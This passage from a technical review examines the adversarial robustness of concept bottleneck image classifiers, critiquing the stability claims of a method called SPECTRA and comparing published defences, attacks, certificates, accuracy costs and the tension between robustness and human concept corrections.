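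The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, causes a related problem when the scores are far apart. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that class's probability. Once the true class leads by about 17, $p$ rounds to 1 and this gradient vanishes. The attack can still use the gradient with respect to a rival class's score to raise that score, until this gradient also vanishes at a lead of roughly 90. Shrunken head weights would make this saturation less likely in SPECTRA. Saturated sigmoids are more plausible, but the baseline has the same sigmoid layer, so they could distort the results for either model.

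AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, guards against some of these failures. It runs APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, and a second version whose loss is unaffected by rescaling all the class scores. It also includes FAB and Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients. But the set is fixed, and a defence may have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits, which an adaptive attack is designed to find.

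Some earlier defences failed because of obfuscated gradients, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in many of the published defences they re-tested. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues report in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense* that only two of those defences, both of which train on attacked images, withstood the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 47% and 15%.

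### A penalty that separates hidden features

Mustafa and colleagues' own defence resembles a stability penalty on a concept layer, although its features have no names. It tries to place the hidden features of different classes so far apart that a small change to the image can't carry the features from one class to another. For a feature vector $f$ of class $y$, with one learned prototype $w_j$ for each of the $k$ classes, the penalty is

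$$\|f-w_y\|^2-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\Big(\|f-w_j\|^2+\|w_y-w_j\|^2\Big).$$

They applied it at three depths of a 110-layer network. With perturbations limited to 0.03 per pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | PGD images made on another, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
| With the penalty | 90.5% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
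| With the penalty and PGD-attacked images | 91.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

The penalty alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 27.2%. Applying it only at the last hidden layer gave 13.6%. SPECTRA's penalty acts even later, on the head alone.

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. Without masking, iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, attacks using the model's own gradients should beat transfer attacks, and accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation grows. Their model passed all three checks, which rules out the crudest kinds of masking. But a model with partial masking could also pass. If gradients were useless on a third of the images, PGD would still beat FGSM on the rest, and large enough perturbations would still reduce accuracy to zero.

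Their results with the Carlini-Wagner attack are a warning sign. An attack with no size limit should succeed on every image, but 29.1% of handwritten digits survived even 1,000 steps on the model trained with the penalty alone. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that survived fell from 84.3% to 63.5% and then 41.1% as the researchers raised a constant that gives misclassification more weight relative to perturbation size. These figures depend on the attack's settings as well as the model, and aren't robust accuracies at any stated perturbation size.

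Mustafa and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which maximises the penalty together with the cross-entropy loss. It lowered accuracy from 27.2% to 27.1% for the model trained with the penalty, and from 46.7% to 44.8% for the one also trained on attacked images. They describe the drop as negligible.

The formula suggests a reason why this attack gained so little. The two terms in $\|f\|^2$ cancel, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the features is

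$$2\Big(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}w_j-w_y\Big),$$

which doesn't depend on where the features are. (The paper gives the gradient in a longer form and doesn't draw this conclusion.) Maximising the penalty therefore pushes the features towards the average of the other prototypes, which may not be near any of them. For example, take a true prototype at (0, 0) and rivals at (3, 0) and (−3, 1), and assign each point to its nearest prototype. Starting from (0, 0), the penalty's gradient points straight up, because the average of the rivals is (0, 0.5). The attacker has to move 5 units in that direction before the class changes, but only 1.5 units towards (3, 0). A better adaptive attack would aim at each rival separately.

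Because of the same cancellation, training can lower the penalty without limit by making the features longer. Longer features can produce larger class scores, which can saturate the softmax. Mustafa and colleagues don't report how large the scores became, so saturation remains a possible cause of masking.

Their transfer tests also show how much the choice of source model matters. They crafted PGD images on four networks and tested them all on the model with the penalty and adversarial training:

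| Network used to craft the images | Accuracy of the defended model |
|---|---|
| Undefended VGG-19 | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained VGG-19 | 72.5% |
| Network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 71.7% |
| The defended model itself | 49.1% |

A defence tested only with images from an undefended network would have looked almost immune. Sridhar's albatross test may have been of this kind.

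### Random changes through an image generator

Zhang and colleagues test whether a concept layer by itself makes a classifier more robust. They freeze the image generator, which is StyleGAN for the birds, and add a module that translates its internal features into concepts and back. This lets them perturb the latent code or flip chosen concepts before the generator produces the bird image.

The two classifiers share the same pretrained ResNet-50. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other is a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to features that are already trained. The test set includes only generated pictures on which the two agree, and their shared answer is treated as correct. Both therefore start at 100% accuracy on these pictures, whatever their accuracy on photos of real birds.

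The table gives the share of predictions that changed under random perturbations of the bird pictures:

| Perturbation | Standard classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent change of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent change of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM changed its answer slightly more often at every size tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference at five flips is statistically significant. Even that significance is probably overstated, because the five random subsets used in each test may share pictures. Some of the changed answers may also be right, since the generator may have drawn a different species.

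The second dataset, RIVAL-10, contains ten easily distinguished categories of everyday objects and animals. Random latent changes hardly affected either classifier, and flipping ten of the dataset's 18 concepts changed only about 6% of each classifier's predictions. Robustness figures therefore depend heavily on how similar the classes are, and Sridhar's 15 species may be easier or harder to confuse than another 15 from the same collection.

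The CBM does not have stronger smoothing certificates on birds either. With Gaussian noise of 0.10 on the latent code, the standard classifier's majority vote matched the reference for 81.7% of pictures, with an average certified radius of 0.103. The CBM's vote matched for 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. For concept flips, the certificates covered on average less than a hundredth of one flip for both classifiers. A single random flip changes over 40% of predictions, so the vote is rarely decisive enough to certify more. On RIVAL-10, the certificates covered about three flips at the highest noise level, again with little difference between the classifiers.

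### A worst-case attack through the generator

Random changes rarely find the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also ran APGD-CE. The attack follows gradients through the classifier and the generator, back to either the latent code or the concept representation. These are the accuracies on the bird pictures, with the result for the smoothed version of each classifier in brackets:

| Attack | Standard classifier | CBM |
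|---|---|---|
| Latent code, size 0.01 | 29.5% (33.5%) | 37.5% (47%) |
| Latent code, size 0.03 | 8% (16.5%) | 23.5% (33.5%) |
| Concepts, size 0.01 | 72% (80.5%) | 60.5% (71%) |
| Concepts, size 0.03 | 44% (58.5%) | 41% (55.5%) |

The CBM held up better when the attacker changed the latent code and worse when the attacker changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer filters out some irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new target. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests the test used 200 pictures. If so, the 15.5-point gap under the stronger latent attack is far beyond chance, but the 3-point gap under the stronger concept attack is not.

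The CBM was more robust under latent attacks, but in the other latent tests it changed its answers more often and had smaller certified radii. The results may differ because average and worst-case robustness can differ, or APGD-CE may have worked less well on the CBM, since cross-entropy is vulnerable to saturation. Zhang and colleagues report no gradient-free attack and no attack with another loss that could separate the two explanations.

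Some of the gain from smoothing may also come from a less effective attack. A majority vote is a count, which has no useful gradient, so an attacker has to average gradients over many noisy copies or find a substitute. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they handled this.

They don't state which norm limits the attack, but their certificates offer a clue. Smoothing the latent code left clean accuracy at 100%, which points to a low noise level. At the lowest level they report, the average certified radius implies that at least 80% of the standard classifier's votes should withstand any latent change with an L2 norm of 0.01. Under attack, only 33.5% did. The limit was therefore probably an L-infinity one. With a latent code of 512 numbers, StyleGAN's usual length, an L-infinity limit of 0.01 allows an L2 change of up to 0.23, far outside the certificate. (This inference isn't in the paper.)

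### When a concept layer helps

Zhang and colleagues also added categories to RIVAL-10. When they added ten similar ones, a latent change of 0.3 altered 8.0% of the standard classifier's predictions and 6.1% of the CBM's. They suggest that concept layers are most useful when the classes resemble one another. But when they repeated the test with a different network, DenseNet-161, the CBM was less stable than the standard classifier, with 10.0% of its predictions altered compared with 6.7%. The choice of pretrained network may matter as much as the similarity of the classes.

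Adding concepts didn't reliably make the CBM more robust. With ten concepts flipped, it changed 5.7% of its answers when the list had 18 concepts, 9.3% with 27 and 3.1% with 36. Ten flips are over half of the shortest list but little more than a quarter of the longest, so these figures mix the effect of the list's length with the severity of the attack.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that CBMs had an advantage under weak to moderate attacks, especially with sequential training. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this advantage to the concept layer removing non-essential variation. Their explanation fits the latent-attack results, but not the results for random latent changes on birds. An advantage limited to weak and moderate attacks could also mean that those attacks had more difficulty finding successful perturbations for CBMs, and that a stronger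 search closed the gap.

None of this directly tests a stability penalty. The CBMs in the generator study had no such penalty, their encoders were frozen, and every picture was artificial. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't replace ordinary pixel-space tests. But the study gives a reason to compare SPECTRA with both an unpenalised CBM and a standard classifier, because a model that improves on the unpenalised CBM could still be easier to attack than a network with no concept layer.

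### Attacks on the model itself

An attacker who can alter the model can change its explanations with little loss of accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked networks that explain their predictions by comparing parts of an image with stored prototypes. They replaced the bird prototypes in a bird classifier called ProtoViT with parts of car photographs and briefly retrained the model. The best version's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although its explanations now matched birds' eyes with headlights.

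They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, using skin-lesion images and bone x-rays. They fine-tuned the model on images with a small patch in one corner and the opposite label, while keeping the explanation close to the original. In one skin-lesion model, the patch changed 91% of predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.1 percentage points. When the attack was free to alter the explanation, the patch changed 97% of predictions.

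Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models (CBMs) for applications where security matters. They argue that an attacker can't swap the concepts for unrelated ones, such as car parts, because their labels are fixed, and that people could more easily notice when a named concept doesn't match the image. They didn't test this argument by attacking any CBMs, and they noted that no one had yet studied backdoors in them.

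A strict disguise is impossible in a CBM, because the class can't change if every concept value stays exactly the same. But a backdoor could shift hundreds of concepts slightly, and a person reading them might not notice. A head that requires larger concept changes to switch classes would make this harder, as long as the attacker doesn't also control the head's training. Ordinary robustness tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because its patch changes a few pixels by much more than the small per-pixel limit those tests use.

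### Tests that would settle a stability claim

A convincing test of SPECTRA would start with one trained, frozen encoder and two heads fitted to it, one with the penalty and one without. The same pixel change would then move the concepts identically in both models, so any difference in pixel robustness would come from the heads. A second comparison, with jointly trained models, would show whether the penalty also improves or harms the encoder.

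The main test is an attack on the pixels through the whole model:

1. For each photograph and each of the 14 wrong species, search for a pixel change that raises the wrong species' score above the true one, using the scores before the softmax.
2. Repeat the search with the raw concept scores in place of the sigmoid outputs. Cap these scores so that the search doesn't waste effort on concepts that have already flipped.
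3. Use several random starting points, and keep increasing the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Check every candidate on the unmodified model and keep the shortest change that works.

An adaptive attacker could also target a specific concept vector, such as that of a real bird from another species, and search for pixels that produce it without using the class loss. The test should also include the attacks Sinha and colleagues used against RCL, which corrupt the concepts while keeping the class fixed, because the explanation can change even when the class doesn't.

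The distances in concept space require no attack at all, because with a linear head a short program can calculate them exactly, even when the concepts must stay between 0 and 1. For a rival $t$, let $a = w_t - w_y$ and let $m_t$ be the true class's lead. The shortest valid change to a tie has the form

$$\delta_j = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mu a_j,\ -c_j,\ 1-c_j\big),$$

where clipping moves any value outside the two limits to the nearest limit. The program increases $\mu$ from zero until $a\cdot\delta$ equals $m_t$. If that never happens, no valid concept vector lets $t$ overtake the true class. The smallest length over all rivals is the exact minimal norm for a correctly classified bird. (This follows from the standard conditions for a quadratic program and isn't in Sridhar's paper.)

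In the hawk and crane example, a bird with both concepts at 1 scores 1 for hawk and 2 for crane. Without limits on the concept values, the shortest change that produces a tie has length 0.2, but it raises "curved beak" above 1. With the limits, only "long legs" can change, and it must fall by 0.25. Applying this calculation to SPECTRA would replace every impossible norm above 17.7 with a true distance, or show that the head never predicts the species in question.

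Transfer and gradient-free attacks can check whether the gradient-based pixel attack is strong enough. The tester should craft adversarial images on the baseline, on an adversarially trained CBM and on a second SPECTRA model trained from a different random start, and run Square Attack. If any of these fools the model on a photograph where the gradient attack failed at the same perturbation size, the gradient attack's results overstate the model's robustness. The tester should also raise the perturbation limit and check that accuracy falls steadily, reaching chance once the attacker can turn every photograph grey.

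Sample size also matters. If half of the roughly 900 photographs of Sridhar's species are used for testing, a robust accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Attacking both models on the same photographs makes the comparison more precise, because only photographs on which exactly one model withstands the attack help show which is more robust. If 225 of the 450 test photographs are of this kind, chance alone would often produce a difference of 15 between the two models' counts, but rarely one above 30. The two albatrosses in Sridhar's figure would add only two to SPECTRA's count.

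## What stability costs in accuracy, concept quality and human control

Sridhar's abstract reports a perturbation norm of "over 4,200" together with an accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no model in the results has both. The model with that norm classifies 61.6% of the test photographs correctly, which is 10.6 percentage points below the 72.2% reached by the model trained without the penalty. The accuracy close to the baseline comes from the model trained with a penalty weight of $\lambda_s = 0.083$, which reaches 70.2% and has a norm of 14.30.

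Even for that model, the 2.2% figure is slightly off, because accuracy falls by 2.0 points, or 2.8% of the baseline's accuracy. The figure may come from a different training run, like the attackability scores reported with it in Sridhar's introduction.

### Accuracy across SPECTRA's sweep

All nine accuracies in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 450. This suggests a test set of 450 photographs, about half of those available for 15 species. (Sridhar doesn't give the size.) On that assumption, the losses are:

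| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Points below the unpenalised model | Points below the best model (77.3%) | Photographs lost against the unpenalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 2.0 | 7.1 | 9 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 12.0 | 17.1 | 54 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 10.6 | 15.7 | 48 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 17.3 | 22.4 | 78 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 26.2 | 31.3 | 118 |

The most accurate model has a penalty weight of only 0.004. It beats the unpenalised model by 5.1 points, or 23 photographs, but is nearly as easy to attack. A weak penalty may reduce overfitting, or this run may have been lucky. Sridhar reports one result per setting, with no repeated random seeds, so the results fit either explanation. The best of nine noisy results is likely to be a little too high, so 7.1 points probably overstates the loss of accuracy at the recommended setting.

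A gap of nine photographs could also be due to chance. If only one of two models is right on each of 90 photographs, and either model is equally likely to be right, their totals will typically differ by 9 or 10. Sridhar's data are therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of several points at $\lambda_s = 0.083$. The losses at 0.092 and above are too large to attribute to chance.

Raising $\lambda_s$ from the recommended 0.083 to 0.092 lowers accuracy by another 10 points. Someone who trains SPECTRA on other species, or from another random start, could easily see a similar drop at the recommended setting. The 54 photographs lost at 0.092 are about as many as a head would lose if it stopped predicting two or three species altogether, which is one of the failures that SPECTRA's unsigned penalty does not prevent. Accuracy for each species would show whether this happened.

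### What the other defences cost

Robust Concept Learning (RCL), which trains the encoder on attacked images, has a clear cost on bird photographs. Sinha and colleagues give these errors on clean images, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
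| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| RCL-Joint | 27% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RCL-Hybrid | 28% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

(The x-ray columns are root mean square errors.) Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of the standard and robust models as similar, which is true for handwritten digits, where every model has a task error of 1–2% and a concept error of 3%. On the birds, RCL-Joint makes 42% more species errors and 46% more concept errors than the joint model, but the erasure attack removes 32% of its concepts, compared with 66% of the joint model's.

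The rise in concept error is surprising, because RCL-Joint gives concepts far more weight in training than the joint model does. Learning from attacked images may be hard enough to raise concept error despite the extra weight. Or the experiments may have used the adversarial term from the paper's pseudocode, which does not train the concepts directly.

Deep Defense adds the length of a DeepFool perturbation to the training loss. Yan and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose in all six of their main comparisons, by between 0.02 and 1.96 points. They attribute this to the link between larger margins and less overfitting. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since they compare each defended network with the same network before fine-tuning.

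Lowering the constant $c$ in the penalty increases robustness but reduces accuracy. The reported settings happen to be points on this trade-off curve where accuracy is the same as or higher than it is without the penalty.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* reports that RNPC, the inference rule that tolerates a few wrong attributes, loses almost no accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy differs from the unmodified circuit's by +0.05, +0.11, 0 and −0.08 points on the four datasets. But every model tested, including an ordinary CBM, scored above 98% on all four. Chen and Zhao had built the datasets so that the classes lay far apart, which leaves little room for a loss to appear. A loss is more likely when two classes differ in a single attribute, because a rule that tolerates one wrong attribute can't also use that attribute to tell the classes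 apart.

### Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that the two conflict. In an example with the same structure, an input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

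The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses that average and reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore stays 95% accurate under attack, but on clean inputs it is almost five points less accurate than one that uses the weak features.

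This conflict comes from the data, and other datasets may not have it. Suppose any two photographs of different species differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel. A rule could then assign an image to a species whenever a real photograph of that species is within $\epsilon$ of it in every pixel. No image can be that close to photographs of two species, so the rule is accurate on the real photographs and robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel. Training may still fail to find such a rule from a limited number of photographs, or may lose accuracy unnecessarily, as with the overly tight Lipschitz limits that Losch and colleagues criticise.

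In the concept layer, when two birds have no attributes in common, a head can keep both of their annotated vectors up to 3.95 from the boundary between them and still classify both birds correctly. To move the boundary further from one vector, the head has to move it closer to the other or misclassify the other bird. This maximum distance is smaller for birds that share attributes.

Work on concept models from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how large the unavoidable cost is. Chen and Zhao define RNPC's cost as the average distance between the class probabilities of the best possible RNPC and the true ones, and they prove an upper bound on it. For each image, the bound uses the class whose attribute patterns fit that image worst. In the digit task, every pattern determines its sum, so for an image that adds up to 26 the bound uses the patterns of some other sum. The distance is then 1, the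 largest value possible, and the bound allows any cost at all. (This consequence isn't in the paper.)

Zhang and colleagues found that, for certificates that count concept flips, flipping concepts more often in the random copies can lower the accuracy of the majority vote while raising the average certified radius. They average the radius only over images that the vote classifies correctly. As accuracy falls, the average covers fewer images, and these are probably the easier ones. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore be a selection effect.

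### Concept accuracy is a separate cost

Class accuracy alone doesn't show how a defence affects the concepts, because a defence can preserve the predicted class and damage the concepts, or do the reverse. On the x-rays, RCL-Hybrid predicts the arthritis grade less accurately than the joint model but the concepts slightly more accurately. On the birds, sequential training has the lowest concept error but a higher species error than joint training.

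Concept accuracy also needs a baseline. A bird photograph has on average 31.4 of the 312 attributes, so a model that has learned nothing and marks every concept as absent is still right 89.9% of the time, with a mean squared error of about 0.10.

Small changes in concept accuracy can accompany large changes in class accuracy. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, trained a standard CBM on the bird photographs and measured both under three conditions:

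| Condition | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and testing | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| Background removed from the test images | 85.3% | 36.0% |
| Only 10% of the concept labels used in training | 85.5% | 10.4% |

Concept accuracy fell by about five points in both cases, while species accuracy fell by 29 points in one and 55 in the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. A defence that lowers concept accuracy by only five points may therefore have damaged the concepts that most affect the head's predictions.

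Sridhar lists the mean squared error of the concepts as an evaluation metric but reports no value for it, and it is hard to guess whether SPECTRA raised or lowered this error. SPECTRA's penalty doesn't act on the encoder directly, but it may shrink the head's weights. The class loss would then have less influence on the encoder, and training would become more like sequential training. SPECTRA could even have improved the concepts, since sequential training roughly halved the concept error on birds in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, though Koh and colleagues found hardly any difference.

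Sridhar reports a "sparsity loss" that falls from 0.9457 without the penalty to 0.0084 at the largest penalty weight, and concludes that only the most essential concepts remain active. The paper never defines this loss. If it were the average concept value, the unpenalised model would mark almost every concept as present, although a typical photograph has only a tenth of them. If it measures the size of the head's weights, the fall would support the suspicion that the head shrinks, but it would not show that the model relies on fewer concepts, because a head with 312 tiny weights per class still uses all 312 concepts.

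The training algorithm also takes a fourth loss weight, $\lambda_r$, as an input but never uses it. The weight may be left over from a sparsity term that Sridhar omitted from the published objective. If the experiments included such a term, its effects on accuracy and concept quality would be mixed with those of the stability penalty.

### The attacker and the corrector need the same change

A head that resists an attacker's edits to the concept layer also resists a person's corrections to it, because nothing in the head's input distinguishes the two.

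In the hawk example, the birder's correction of "curved beak" from 0.9 to 0.1 takes 2.4 off the hawk's lead of 1.5 and changes the prediction. If a stability penalty moved the boundary from 0.3 to 0.6 away from this concept vector, the hawk's lead would double to 3.0, and it would still lead by 0.6 after the same correction. Even lowering the beak value to zero would not change the prediction.

The number of corrections has a simple lower limit. (The derivation that follows is not from a source.) Let $\rho$ be the true distance from the predicted concept vector to the nearest decision boundary. Correcting one concept moves it by at most 1, so correcting $m$ concepts moves the vector by at most $\sqrt{m}$. The class can change only if

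$$\sqrt{m} \ge \rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \rho^2.$$

| True distance to the boundary | Fewest corrections that can change the class |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1 |
| 1.97 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 14.30 | 205 |
| above 17.7 | impossible with 312 concepts |

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits interventions to a budget of $b$ corrected concepts and defines their benefit as the resulting improvement in the model's performance. If the concept vector must move 14.30 to change the class, a user needs a budget of at least 205, even when each correction moves a concept by 1. Most corrections move a concept by less than that, so the number needed would usually be higher. A typical image also contains fewer than 205 errors. If the encoder gets 9% of the 312 concepts wrong, a user who corrects all 28 of them moves the vector by about 5.3.

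Sridhar measures distances from the annotated vectors, while a correction starts from the encoder's prediction, so the table doesn't apply to SPECTRA without a further step. Suppose every annotated vector really were 14.30 from the nearest boundary, and consider a photograph that the model misclassifies. There are two possibilities:

- The head gives the wrong class for the annotated vector too. Correcting every concept then leaves the answer wrong.
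- The head gives the right class for the annotated vector. The encoder's prediction must then lie across a boundary, at least 14.30 away, which requires errors in at least 205 concepts.

At $\lambda_s = 0.083$, the model misclassifies about 134 of the 450 photographs. If the true norm is 14.30, a prediction would generally change only if the encoder made so many concept errors that it was useless. Predictions would then be protected against almost every concept error, but users could fix almost none of the misclassifications by correcting concepts. If the true distances are much shorter, as the earlier analysis suggests, corrections may work normally, but the protection is weaker. Replacing the predicted concepts with the annotated ones and recounting the misclassifications would help to decide between these cases, but Sridhar reports no intervention results.

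RNPC has a discrete version of the same conflict. If the recogniser reads 6 3 7 4 6 as 9 8 1 7 7, a user has to correct three digits before the predicted sum changes from 32 to 26. An attacker also has to corrupt three digits to change it from 26 to 32.

### Ways around the conflict

A penalty can treat right and wrong predictions differently, as Deep Defense does. Applying the same rule to predicted concept vectors would make correct answers harder to overturn and wrong answers easier to fix. It would make wrong answers easier to fix only when they resemble mistakes in the training data, because there are no labels at test time to show which answers are wrong.

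The system can identify which concept values came from a person and give them more influence. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) stores a covariance between the concepts, so correcting one concept can also shift related ones, which moves the concept vector further. Its training procedure corrects randomly chosen concepts and minimises the loss of the prediction computed from the updated values. This trains the model to respond to correct values, whereas a penalty on the head trains it to respond less to any change. An attacker with access to the correction interface would gain the same extra influence as the user.

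Making the encoder more stable avoids the conflict more directly. Someone who attacks by altering only the photograph can affect the prediction only through the encoder, which a person correcting a concept bypasses. If the head stays the same, a more stable encoder makes the attack harder without changing how effective each correction is.

When there is no attack, a user of the RCL-Joint model has more concepts to correct than a user of the joint model. With 112 bird concepts, the error rates reported by Sinha and colleagues correspond to about 21 wrong concepts per clean photograph for RCL-Joint, 15 for the joint model and 8 for sequential training. RCL also trains the head together with the encoder, at least in the second half of training, so the head may change too. Sinha and colleagues evaluate RCL by its errors and by the success of attacks, neither of which measures how well corrections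 work.

The available measurements of intervention come from models not trained against attacks. Huang and colleagues tested correct and deliberately wrong interventions on three models: a standard CBM, a model that represents each concept by a longer vector, and a CBM with a penalty that groups the encoder's filters by concept. On the bird data, the model with longer vectors gained less from correct values than the other two, and it lost less than the model with the grouping penalty when all the values were wrong. The geometric argument predicts this pattern, but each curve comes from one training run and the models differ in more than their responsiveness.

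*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts can increase a standard CBM's error, even without a stability penalty. It attributes this to extra information leaking into the concept values. The head learns to use that information, and overwriting a value with the annotation removes it. A penalty that limits this leakage can make corrections more reliable. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with such a penalty became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more randomly chosen groups of concepts, with results averaged over five repetitions.

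The closest test to intervention under attack uses random noise. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) blended each input with an equal amount of Gaussian noise and then supplied the true concept values. Performance recovered when the form of the second stage matched the real relation between concepts and answer. Noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size, but a similar test of RCL could attack the photographs, correct the concepts one at a time, and plot accuracy against the number of corrections for the defended and undefended models. The undefended model would start with fewer wrong concepts on clean photographs and probably more under attack, so comparing the curves would show how strong an attack has to be before the defended model needs fewer corrections.
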